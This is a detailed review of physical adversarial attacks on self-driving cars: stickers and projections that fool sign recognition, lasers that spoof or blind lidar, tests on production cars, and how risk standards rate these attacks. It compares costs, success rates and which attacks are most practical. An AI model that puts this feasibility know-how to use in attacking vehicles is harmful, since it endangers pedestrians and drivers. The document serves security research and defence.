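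They also drove a car towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h on a private road shortly before sunset. The attack succeeded in every case against the classifiers and more than 77 per cent of the time against the detectors. A phone in the car recorded the video, and again no software was driving the car.

The team calculated that a $3,200 projector would work from 7.5 metres and a $44,379 model from 13 metres, which is less than twice the distance for about fourteen times the price. The attacker also has to keep the equipment near the sign throughout the attack.

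*SLAP* offers some of the clearest evidence on whether a pattern computed on one model works against another. In the dimmest light, a pattern computed on Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLO in 98.7 per cent of frames, and a pattern computed on YOLO hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4 per cent. Both patterns hid it from Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested, but the team left out frames from more than six metres away, where the service missed most signs anyway. At 300 lux, still dimmer than a clear sunset, the YOLO pattern's success rate against Mask R-CNN fell from 73.4 to 3.6 per cent. Patterns computed on the detectors did poorly against the classifiers even in dim light. An attacker without the target's model can therefore succeed, but depends on the target running similar software and on the evening being dark.

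Lovisotto and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on altered images. In the dimmest setting, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.96 to about 20 per cent on the first classifier and from 100 to 0.06 per cent on the second. The first classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs fell by 0.39 percentage points from 98.47 per cent. Even if retraining stopped every attack, that loss would be worthwhile under Raff and colleagues' rule only if at least one sign in about 250 were under attack. The result also slightly overstates the defence's effectiveness, because the attacker had no chance to design new patterns against the retrained models.

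### Lasers against newer sensors

After Petit, research on lidar spoofing focused on creating false objects and, for years, on a single sensor, Velodyne's VLP-16. Early attacks could add about ten false points to the sensor's image. Later ones could add about 200, enough to make a detector report an object. Researchers generally assumed that an attacker could arrange these points in any shape.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested that assumption on nine lidars. They improved the spoofer's optics and electronics until it could inject more than 6,000 points, and produced recognisable shapes of a car and a person. But they could control the shape on only one of the nine, the VLP-16, which was the sensor from which the field had been drawing general conclusions.

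To place a false point, the attacker has to fire the laser at exactly the right moment, which requires knowing the lidar's scanning pattern and following it in real time. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, and some give the pulses a kind of fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but they also defeat attacks that depend on synchronisation.

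Newer sensors make it much harder to create false objects, but they don't stop a cruder attack that hides real ones, which is more dangerous for a pedestrian. Sato and colleagues found that an attacker can do this by flooding the sensor with rapid pulses, without synchronising them or knowing the scanning pattern. The false returns drown out the real ones, and the objects that produced the real returns disappear from the sensor's view. Against vulnerable sensors, this could erase an area of ten metres by ten, enough for five cars.

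In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that finds the lidar on an approaching car, tracks it and keeps a laser aimed at it. Nobody had previously spoofed the lidar of a car moving faster than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away. On a private test road, they used the system on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to hide a pedestrian beside the lane from its lidar. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, it succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian.

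At that speed, the car needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. If the attack stopped working exactly 20 metres from a person in the car's path and the car took half a second to respond, it would travel more than eight metres before braking and hit the person at nearly 40 km/h.

A second version of the attack, against a lidar with fingerprinting, succeeded every time at distances beyond 40 metres but only 50 per cent of the time between 20 and 30 metres. Without any attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time at that closer range. If the success rate counts every frame in which the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack made no difference at that range.

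A person drove the car in these high-speed tests. The team also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. During an attack at 5 km/h, the vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and drove into it. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These are among the few results in this literature for a whole vehicle making its own decisions. The vehicle carried an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, which the team needed to create the false wall. Nobody has yet tested an attack at high speed on a self-driving car with a newer sensor.

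Forcing a car to stop is easier than causing a collision, even with the same equipment, because the deception doesn't have to last as long. To hide a pedestrian, the attack has to work in nearly every frame, since a single detection may be enough to make the car brake. Sato and colleagues point out that a false wall can cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few frames.

Other teams have attacked the car's estimate of its own position, which many self-driving systems obtain by matching lidar measurements to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, with all three of the popular matching methods it tested on real ground vehicles. An error that large could make a car leave the road or ignore a traffic light. But Nagata, Koide and colleagues say in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) that conventional lidar spoofing often fails in cities and indoors,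 where the software has many features to match. Their version works better there. They also describe a defence that compares the lidar position with the inertial unit's estimate, using equipment that autonomous vehicles commonly have.

Researchers disagree about how serious the lidar problem is. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability*, an article on an earlier removal attack, says that updates to the sensors or their software should fix the vulnerability. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) considers existing measures insufficient, because jamming leaves almost random noise from which software can't recover the scene.

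Part of the disagreement comes from whether a "fix" means noticing jamming or seeing through it. Jamming should be easy to notice, since it looks nothing like a normal street, but seeing through it is hard. A car that notices it can slow down or stop, which would protect the pedestrian but also give a prankster with a laser the forced stop he wanted.

### Why laser prices differ

The $60 laser and the 2025 system are both described as "lidar spoofing", so a reader could easily combine the price of one with the results of the other. The 2025 team calls its own system "costly". *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (2022) reports that one timing device used in lidar spoofing costs thousands of dollars alone and is as big as a microwave oven.

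Much of the gap comes from movement. Petit's lidar stayed still on a bench, close to the attacker's equipment. A person can't see the lidar on an approaching car 100 metres away, so the 2025 system has to locate it automatically. It also has to aim precisely, because a small error at that distance misses by metres, and it needs enough power and a wide enough beam to cover the sensor despite the remaining errors. With half as many beams and lenses half the size, the attack removed 61 per cent of the pedestrian's lidar points at 20 to 30 metres, down from 97 per cent.

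The goals differ too. Petit's team only had to make something appear, which took a few misplaced echoes. Hiding a pedestrian means suppressing almost all the real returns. Sato and colleagues estimate that at least 95 per cent of a person's points must be removed before the detector is completely fooled. The 2015 lidar also lacked the randomised timing and fingerprinting found in some later models. The cheap device created a false object on a stationary sensor, and there is no reason to expect a device at that price to hide a person on a fast road, as the expensive one did.

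### Published code and the skill that remains

The code for *SLAP* and *SLAMSpoof* is public, as are the data, code and hardware designs from the 2023 lidar study. The *SLAMSpoof* software also calculates where an attack on a vehicle's position estimate would be most effective, which would otherwise take an expert to judge.

Published code and plans help a newcomer more with some attacks than with others. Computing a pattern mostly means running software, so published code removes much of the difficulty, though the attacker still has to get the colours and the light right. Laser attacks depend more on hardware. Careful work on optics and electronics raised the number of false points from 200 to 6,000, and someone with the plans would still have to build and align the device.

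The authorship of the recent lidar work also suggests that the skill hasn't spread far. Researchers at Keio University in Japan took part in both the 2023 and 2025 studies, four members of the 2025 team later wrote *D-SLAMSpoof* with one other colleague, and a Keio group hosts the *SLAMSpoof* code. This is weak evidence, because criminals with the same skill wouldn't publish their work. A better test would be to give the files to a competent student and measure how long they take to reproduce the attack.

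The clearest drop in required skill came with the phantom pictures of 2020, which took less expertise than the stickers of 2017 because they involved no calculation.

### What the tests leave out

| Attack | Stated cost | Knowledge and skill | What the team tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pointer at a camera (2015) | under $60 | black-box; little skill | driver-assistance camera, indoors | vehicle ahead not detected |
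| False lidar echoes (2015) | under $60, probably without laboratory equipment | black-box; electronics | one lidar, indoors | false walls at 40 to 70 metres |
| Stickers on a stop sign (2017) | "low-cost" | white-box; machine learning | two classifiers | wrong label in 84.8% and 87.5% of frames from a moving car; no effect on two standard detectors |
| Phantom pictures (2020) | $300 projector | no computed pattern; image editing | Tesla Model X and a Mobileye device | braking and steering |
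| Computed projection (2021) | $1,500 projector | white-box for the best results; machine learning | two detectors and two classifiers | sign hidden 77% to 100% of the time at dusk |
| Laser hiding a pedestrian (2025) | "costly" | black-box; optics, electronics and tracking | lidar and detector on a car with a human driver, 60 km/h | at least 96% success until 20 metres away |
| Same method, self-driving vehicle (2025) | "costly" | as above | whole vehicle, 5 km/h | drove into an inflatable car |

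The evidence of danger is stronger for the expensive attacks. The cheapest attack that affected a whole car used the $300 projector to make a car with a person at the wheel detect an object that wasn't there. No attack in the table both cost less than $100 and caused a collision.

The percentages can't be used directly as p in the attacker's rule. The 2025 team rented a straight, flat private road, kept other people off it, and knew when the car would arrive and how high its lidar was. A real attacker would have to find such a place and wait for the right vehicle, among traffic that might block the laser. Robotaxis may also have defences unknown to outsiders, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge. Still, they saw no major technical obstacle to using their system on public roads, and before publishing they warned companies that use lidar.

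The experiments provide even less evidence about q, because researchers work with permission and nobody is trying to catch them. A test on a closed road can't show whether a system that has to sit beside a road and follow a car with a laser would attract attention or pass for surveying equipment.

These results also lack a comparison with cruder methods. Sato and colleagues mention throwing rocks and shooting as alternatives, but argue that spoofing differs because it attacks the technology itself and so could damage a self-driving service's reputation. A competitor or someone with a grudge might plausibly want that. If the attacker only wants the car to stop, the useful experiment would compare the laser with a traffic cone on cost and success rate.

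## Tests on cars sold to the public

Researchers can run a laboratory model on thousands of images and see its output for each one, but the manufacturer of a car sold to the public keeps the software secret. Often the only visible result is a symbol on the dashboard, which shows that an attack failed but not why. An attacker will usually have to design a pattern on a different model and rely on transfer, meaning that the pattern also fools the car.

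### One kind of car at a time

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, took this route to make a production car misread speed limits. They expected fewer than 5 per cent of their patterns to transfer to the car, so finding a few that worked could have meant printing hundreds of full-size signs. Instead, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from different angles and tested the photographs on a second model that stood in for the car's. They couldn't use the car itself because its sign recognition worked only while it was moving. About 100 candidates passed, and the team printed some of them.

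On a test track in the Negev desert, about 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. That figure includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute instead of misreading the limit. It covers only signs that had passed the selection, so the rate for the original 1,500 was probably far lower. Generating those 1,500 patterns one after another, at one to four minutes of computing each, would take 25 to 100 hours.

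Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, also from 2019, describes attacks on lane markings. The team had broken into a Tesla's driver-assistance computer, so it could feed in its own images and read the results directly. The smallest change that hid a lane line on a real road was so conspicuous that the team thought a driver would notice it. Creating a false lane was much easier, and a few small stickers led the car towards the oncoming lane. The team suspected that Tesla had trained the software on many worn and partly covered lines, which would explain why lines were hard to hide and may also have made the software more likely to mistake a few marks for a lane.

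Morgulis and colleagues write that nobody had yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla said the attack was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override the system at any time. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also acknowledged that the research had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill". The stickers were cheap and easy to obtain.

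*The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports that the security company McAfee tricked a Tesla into speeding with even simpler material, a strip of tape on a speed limit sign. The camera read 35 mph as 85 and the cruise control accelerated, but according to Arkansas Online, the researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely. McAfee said the problem posed no serious risk to motorists. The tape cost almost nothing, but the findings came out of 18 months of research.

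The trick worked on two models from 2016, but ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* reports that it failed on newer versions of both, and that Tesla had stopped using hardware from Mobileye, the camera's maker, in 2017. According to McAfee, neither company planned to fix the existing cars, although Mobileye said its more recent cameras handled such cases. Private cars stay on the road for many years, so some will still have the weakness long after the manufacturer has changed its hardware.

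### Four cars and thirty combinations

These tests showed that attacks could work on real cars, but not how many cars they would work on. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* by trying several published attacks on four cars. All four were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers list five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four they tested.

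The team estimates that its set-up represents at least 33.2 per cent of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. It divided the sales of all five brands by an upper limit on the number of cars sold with sign recognition. It included a brand that it didn't test and assumed that every model from a brand uses the same system. Leaving out the untested brand would reduce the share to between about 19 and 30 per cent, depending on which brand it was. The evidence is still much broader than a test on a single car.

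The team chose three hiding attacks that had already shown some transfer in the physical world: a later version of the stop-sign stickers, redesigned for detectors; SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019); and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers with advice from the original researchers. It designed each attack on two surrogates, which are open models that stand in for the unknown model in the car. Two of the cars could detect stop signs and three could detect speed limits, with one car doing both. This made five functions to attack and 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function.

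The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A person drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without an attack, the cars recognised the signs in every run.

| Hiding attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that worked |
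|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, detector version | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit detection or on any function of the other three cars.

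The published rates would have been a poor guide for an attacker choosing between these methods. FTE had by far the best record and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, yet it failed on all four cars here. The stickers had the worst record but worked perfectly in one combination. Wang and colleagues could not determine why one car's stop-sign detection was weaker than the research models'. They suggest that its maker may have adjusted it to avoid false alarms, or that newer model designs are slow to reach production cars.

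Three runs are enough to show that an attack can work but not to rule one out, because a pattern that succeeds one time in five would still fail all three runs about half the time. The average of 6.67 per cent also combines uneven results. Two of the six patterns worked every time on the vulnerable stop-sign function, while no pattern ever worked on the other four functions.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

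Wang and colleagues propose that the software's memory is part of the explanation. Once the software detects a sign, it keeps the sign and its position in memory until the car has passed it. The team tested this by showing a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removing the sign, waiting for up to a minute and then driving past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically discards it within three seconds.

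When a car's software remembers the signs it has detected, hiding a real sign becomes harder and making the software detect a false one becomes easier. Suppose the software has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as the car approaches. A hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each chance has to work at all 20, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. The probability of 20 successes is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. An appearing attack that works 10 per cent of the time at each chance needs only one success, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

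In practice, a pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next, so the chances aren't independent. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work 90 per cent of the time and the appearing attack 10 per cent. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent chances.

The team's own metrics allow the success rate to vary with distance. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, hᵢ for hiding and aᵢ for appearing. The success rates for the whole approach are then

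hiding = ∏ hᵢ^(k/n)

appearing = 1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢ)^(k/n)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the stretches together, and k is the number of chances the software has to store the sign. It equals d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the software can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time in which it can store a detection.

Earlier papers usually averaged the success rate over all the frames, which can be very misleading. A pattern that completely hides a sign for only half the approach averages 50 per cent, but it never hides the sign from a car with this kind of memory. A false sign that the car detects for only half the approach succeeds every time. If the success rate is 50 per cent in every stretch and the software has five chances to detect the sign, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time and showing a false one succeeds 96.9 per cent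 of the time.

Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres, and compared the two ways of scoring. They did this for the model each attack was designed on and for six other research models.

| Hiding attack | Original model, average over frames | Original model, whole approach | Other models, average over frames | Other models, whole approach |
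|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, detector version | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the attacks did better over the whole approach on unfamiliar models than on the one they were designed for. On the original model, each nearly stopped working for a few metres. FTE's success rate there was 3.1 per cent, low enough to ruin its overall result however well the pattern performs elsewhere.

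An appearing attack from the same SIB paper had a success rate of 87.6 per cent on the original model and 64.2 per cent on the others. It had looked much weaker than the hiding attack when results were averaged over frames. The team also tested a refinement meant to make false signs work over a longer range. It raised the average over frames from below 70 per cent to above 80 per cent, but raised the success rate over the whole approach only from 98.2 to 100 per cent. An attacker has little reason to learn the refinement if a cruder sign already works almost every time.

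These percentages are rough because the team knew only that one second was long enough for t, not its exact value, so it averaged the results over values from a twentieth of a second to one second. A car at 30 mph covers 30 metres in a little over two seconds, so the software could have between two and about 45 chances.

Memory can't explain every failed attack on the real cars, because every attack also failed on the one car without it. The patterns probably didn't transfer, at least to that car. The car whose stop-sign detection failed does have memory. The low speed of the tests also made the attacks harder. A car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance from which the tests began, while a car at 30 mph takes less than four. A hiding attack on an ordinary road would have to last only a sixth as long, so the results may understate its chances of success.

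### False signs on production cars

When Wang and colleagues tested the cars themselves, they tried only attacks that hide signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of attacks that make false signs appear. The team, two of whom had also worked on the four-car test, used an image generator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to produce designs that look like graffiti or a logo to a person but that a recognition model classifies as traffic signs. They tried to make two production cars report a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign. Over ten drives past each arrangement, the false signs appeared on the cars' displays 97 per cent of the time.

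This result is striking for a black-box attack, and it fits the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. The team moved each car away between runs to clear its memory, so a success in one run couldn't carry over to the next. But the tests covered only two cars and two types of sign, and Ma and colleagues say they don't understand why the designs transfer so well.

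The cars only displayed the false signs. The team used a driving simulator to test whether a false stop sign would stop a vehicle. The team's own design caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while three other appearing attacks, including the one from the SIB paper, never did. The SIB design worked only within about 15 metres, which was too late to affect the vehicle's decision. A single detection may be enough to put a symbol on the dashboard, but the software has to detect the false sign early for the car to stop.

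The disguise was only partly convincing. Of 121 people surveyed, 21 per cent thought the design was a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one, but only 41 per cent thought the design was likely to appear in daily life. An attacker who doesn't need a disguise could put up a copy of an ordinary sign. In the control runs of the four-car test, the cars recognised every normal sign that the researchers had placed on a roof where no sign belonged. But a copy would also mislead human drivers.

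False signs are easy to create and hard to defend against because a single false detection is enough for the attack to succeed. A defence against hiding, by contrast, needs the software to detect the real sign only once. Ma and colleagues tried three programs that look for adversarial patches in the image. The most effective reduced the attack's success rate to 44 per cent, but the model then detected only 4 per cent of genuine signs. Another preserved 97 per cent of genuine detections but let the attack succeed 83 per cent of the time.

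### What the price of a sticker leaves out

The materials for all these attacks are cheap, but finding out which pattern works on which car is harder. Someone who tried the 30 combinations from the four-car test in random order would need access to several cars and, on average, about ten attempts to find one that worked. Someone targeting one of the three resistant cars could try every pattern without success, and nothing on the dashboard would indicate what to change.

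Testing is worth paying for because an untested attack will probably fail. In the earlier example, where success was worth $500, a $5 attack had to work at least 51 per cent of the time to be worthwhile. A randomly chosen pattern works only 6.67 per cent of the time. A pattern that has worked three times out of three on the same model of car may well be reliable enough, but the cost of the attack then includes the tests as well as the sticker.

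The testing itself isn't prohibitively expensive. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented their cars, and three runs with each of 14 signs took a little over two hours per car. They estimate that 30 runs with each would take at least ten hours. Before the tests, specialists had to rebuild three attacks without the original code, which took more effort than the testing. Many researchers still don't test on cars because of the trouble involved. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, tested a sign attack by printing it on A4 paper, photographing it and running the photographs through research models.

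Publication can reduce these costs for the next attacker. Ma and colleagues needed 27 minutes of computing to produce a design, and they intend to release their code and all their examples. If the designs transfer to other cars as well as they did to the first two, a new attacker could skip most of the search. Wang and colleagues withheld the most valuable information, which was the identity of the vulnerable car. They reported the weakness to its manufacturer, which could remove it with an update.

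All the cars in these tests were built for a human driver, who can still see a stop sign that the dashboard doesn't show and ignore an absurd speed limit. A robotaxi has no driver, so the same error could be more dangerous. However, robotaxis may also have maps and other sensors to check the camera against. The rooftop tests don't show how much these help, because the signs were temporary and wouldn't have been on any map. An attacker would also find it harder to test a robotaxi, since nobody can rent one and drive it repeatedly past a sheet of stickers.

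## Expert ratings of likelihood

Testing an attack on real cars takes time and money, and most published attacks have never been tested this way. Some researchers therefore rate attacks from their published descriptions, to help manufacturers and officials decide which to worry about first. The rankings depend heavily on which factors the researchers count.

### The Irvine ranking

In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Chakraborty and Chen of the University of California, Irvine, present what they call the first quantitative risk assessment of physical attacks on autonomous vehicles. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the attacks into eight kinds. They define "daily-life risk" as the likelihood that someone will use a given kind of attack in real life, which is different from its success rate. For example, a laser attack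 has a high success rate, but they think few people would use it because the equipment costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street.

They list seven metrics that affect this likelihood: the knowledge an attacker needs, effectiveness, robustness to weather and light, deployability (how easy the attack is to carry out), stealth (how hard the set-up is to notice), cost, and whether researchers tested the attack on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle. So far they have scored only deployability, stealth and cost. Each gets 1 if it strongly favours the attacker, 2/3 if it falls in between and 1/3 if it favours the attacker least. The score is the product of the three values.

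| Kind of attack | Deployability | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Coated camouflage | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

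Coated camouflage, for example, covers a whole object such as a car with a computed pattern. Applying it takes moderate effort, an observer might find it suspicious, and the materials are cheap, so it scores 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.44. A laser gets the lowest value on all three metrics, so it scores 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.04. A printed picture of a pedestrian ranks first because anyone with a printer can make one and it can pass for a roadside advertisement.

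Chakraborty and Chen recommend that developers and policymakers give priority to printed images. They also presented their ranking to policymakers in a brief, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024).

### How much the scores can bear

The values are the researchers' own judgement. They call them "subjective" and say that obtaining the real ones would require a user study.

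Formally, each score is the probability that an attacker will use the method, so a score of 1 would mean that an attacker is certain to use printed images. The multiplication is also questionable. Chakraborty and Chen justify it by assuming that the metrics affect the attacker's choice independently, but that assumption isn't enough. Suppose 10 per cent of attackers would choose a certain method, and its cost and visibility don't affect that share. The probability is still 10 per cent when both are known, but multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 gives 1 per cent. The scores make more sense as an index for comparing attacks than as probabilities.

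The metrics also overlap. A large laser system is expensive, hard to set up and easy to notice partly because it consists of a lot of equipment. Counting the three low values as a single disadvantage would give the laser a score of 0.33, the same as the 3D object.

Cost is rated on a scale with only three levels, so it can at most triple an attack's score, however large the difference in price. Projection gets the same cost rating as the $10,000 laser, although the projector that made a Tesla brake cost $300. Rating projection as cheap would raise its score from 0.04 to 0.11 and move it to fifth place.

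A more serious problem is that the score includes neither the chance of success nor the damage. Effectiveness is one of the four metrics left for later, and damage is not among them. If effectiveness were added on the same scale, with patches at 1/3 and everything else at 1, the patch score would fall to 0.67 × 1/3 = 0.22, and patches would drop from second place to fourth, behind camouflage and 3D objects.

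Even 1/3 may be too high for patches meant to hide a sign. Researchers from the same group later tested such patches on commercial cars and measured an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent, which would lower the score to 0.044, just above projection, lasers and sound. But patterns designed to make a false sign appear worked 97 per cent of the time on two production cars. That rate would give patches a score of 0.65 and leave them in second place, so a single score for patches doesn't show the difference between the two types.

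These recalculations are biased against patches because they assume that every other attack works perfectly. A printed pedestrian may not fool a car that also measures depth. If printed images had an effectiveness of 1/3 against such a car, their score would fall to 0.33, so the ranking could differ between vehicles.

### How the car industry rates an attack

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, assessors add up the points for the five feasibility factors, then rate the damage to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) from negligible to severe. Feasibility and impact together give a risk value from 1 to 5. As *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* explains, only an attack with high feasibility and severe impact gets a 5.

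Kühr and colleagues applied this method to published attacks on cameras, including the stop-sign stickers of 2017. They assigned the stickers 8 points for needing several experts, 11 for needing full knowledge of the model, 1 for working within ten metres and none for equipment. The total of 20 means low feasibility. To combine this with the impact, they number both ratings from 1 to 4 and use a formula that amounts to

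risk = 5 × impact × feasibility / 16

rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of 1. The stickers have a major impact (3) and low feasibility (2), so the result is 5 × 3 × 2 / 16 = 1.9, or a risk of 2.

Projected phantoms, the flat pictures that a Tesla treated as real objects, were given 6 points for expertise and 4 for specialised equipment. The total of 10 means high feasibility, which combined with a severe impact gives a risk of 5. The impact rating is based on what could happen, as the tests caused braking and steering but no collision.

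| Attack | Irvine score for this kind of attack | Feasibility according to Kühr and colleagues | Risk according to Kühr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | 0.67 (second of eight) | low | 2 |
| Projected phantoms | 0.04 (joint last) | high | 5 |
| Laser pointer aimed at a camera | 0.04 (joint last) | high | 4 |

The two rating systems rank these attacks in opposite orders. More than half of the stickers' 20 points come from the knowledge they require, which the Irvine score leaves out. Kühr and colleagues, in turn, don't consider whether passers-by would notice the attacker. They measure the window of opportunity by distance, so a projector that works from more than ten metres away gets no points for that factor, even if everyone in the street can see it.

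The laser ratings differ because the Irvine category combines a $10,000 lidar attack with much simpler uses of light, while Kühr and colleagues rated the laser pointer separately. They noted that it needs only standard equipment and little expertise.

Small changes in the assumptions would also change the stickers' rating. If someone published a pattern that worked without knowledge of the model, the 11 points for knowledge would disappear, feasibility would become high and the risk would rise from 2 to 4. Kühr and colleagues left out elapsed time because they thought its meaning would be distorted for attacks on hardware, but adding 17 points for several months of development would bring the total to 37 and reduce the risk to 1.

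### One attack, four ratings

Ratings of attacks on a car's electronics show the same sensitivity as those for stickers. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* examines how the standard treats these attacks. In one example, the attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check that a computer makes before accepting new software. Breier and Hou give this attack 27 points for whoever does it first, 11 for a later attacker who owns the car or a spare part, 15 for someone in a workshop and 21 for a stranger who has to remove and replace the part unnoticed. These totals cover all four feasibility ratings, from very low to high, although the part is equally well protected in every case.

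The standard also offers two other example methods for rating feasibility, and both automatically give "very low" to any attack that requires physical access. One looks only at the route of attack, so an attack over a network is highly feasible and a physical one isn't. The other multiplies four weights:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack route, C for complexity, P for the access rights the attacker needs and U for whether a user has to do something. V is 0.20 for physical access, so E can't exceed 0.91 even when the other three weights favour the attacker as much as possible. Any score up to 1.05 counts as very low, so every physical attack gets that rating.

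These rules suit attacks on software better than attacks with stickers. Before using them, an assessor would have to decide whether altering a road sign counts as physical access to the car. If it does, covering the sign with a bag and sticking on a pattern that took months to compute would both get the lowest feasibility rating.

Some criticism comes from within the industry. Breier and Hou cite work by Greiner and colleagues, who found that adding up points gives inconsistent and often unrealistic results, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

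Smart-card certification improves on the car standard by rating the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, much as design cost is separated from unit cost. Breier and Hou propose rating hardware attacks for a later attacker who reproduces a known method, unless evidence shows that the development work must be repeated for each unit. Vehicles stay on the road for well over a decade, which leaves plenty of time for methods to spread.

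The ratings also formalize the argument that attackers prefer easier methods. If a simple attack can cause all the damage of a sophisticated one and is no harder on any of the five factors, the sophisticated one can't raise the overall rating, because assessors can rate the whole threat by its most feasible route. For example, a sticker on a stop sign wouldn't raise the rating if the attacker could put a bag over the sign instead, unless the attacker wants to leave human drivers unaffected.

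*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) points out that feasibility and impact ratings also don't measure how well an attack evades the vehicle's monitoring system. Two attacks can therefore have the same risk value even though the car would detect one of them far more often.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, report an attack's damage and each measure of its effort separately, because they found no common unit for steps, minutes and memory. They measured an attack that corrupts the training data of a sign-recognition model, which requires access to the data and so isn't a physical attack. It took 21 steps, about 17 minutes of computing, 9 per cent of the processor's capacity and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Separate measures make attacks harder to rank, but they let the reader distinguish a quick, difficult attack from a slow, easy one.

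### Trying to repeat a published attack

Attempting an attack is one way to rate its feasibility with less guesswork. Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They used a general cybersecurity framework, in which risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, rather than the car standard. They judged feasibility by whether a competent outsider can reproduce a published attack and whether it would still work in real conditions.

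Hamon and Junklewitz chose GRAPHITE, a method for computing patches that make a model misread traffic signs, because it was advanced and came with public code. It works as both a white-box and a black-box attack, and they tested the white-box version. The code had faults they had to fix, and the paper left out some of the settings, so they wrote their own implementation. The original researchers had reported that their patches worked in 77.53 per cent of simulated views of the sign. Hamon and Junklewitz reached 75.37 per cent with the same kinds of simulated change, but only 54.97 per cent with a different set. The patches seemed to be partly tailored to the conditions used to design them.

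They then simulated errors in printing and placing the patch, as well as changes in the camera's view. Changing the perspective alone reduced the success rate from 70 per cent to 23 per cent, and combining several changes reduced it to between 7 and 18 per cent.

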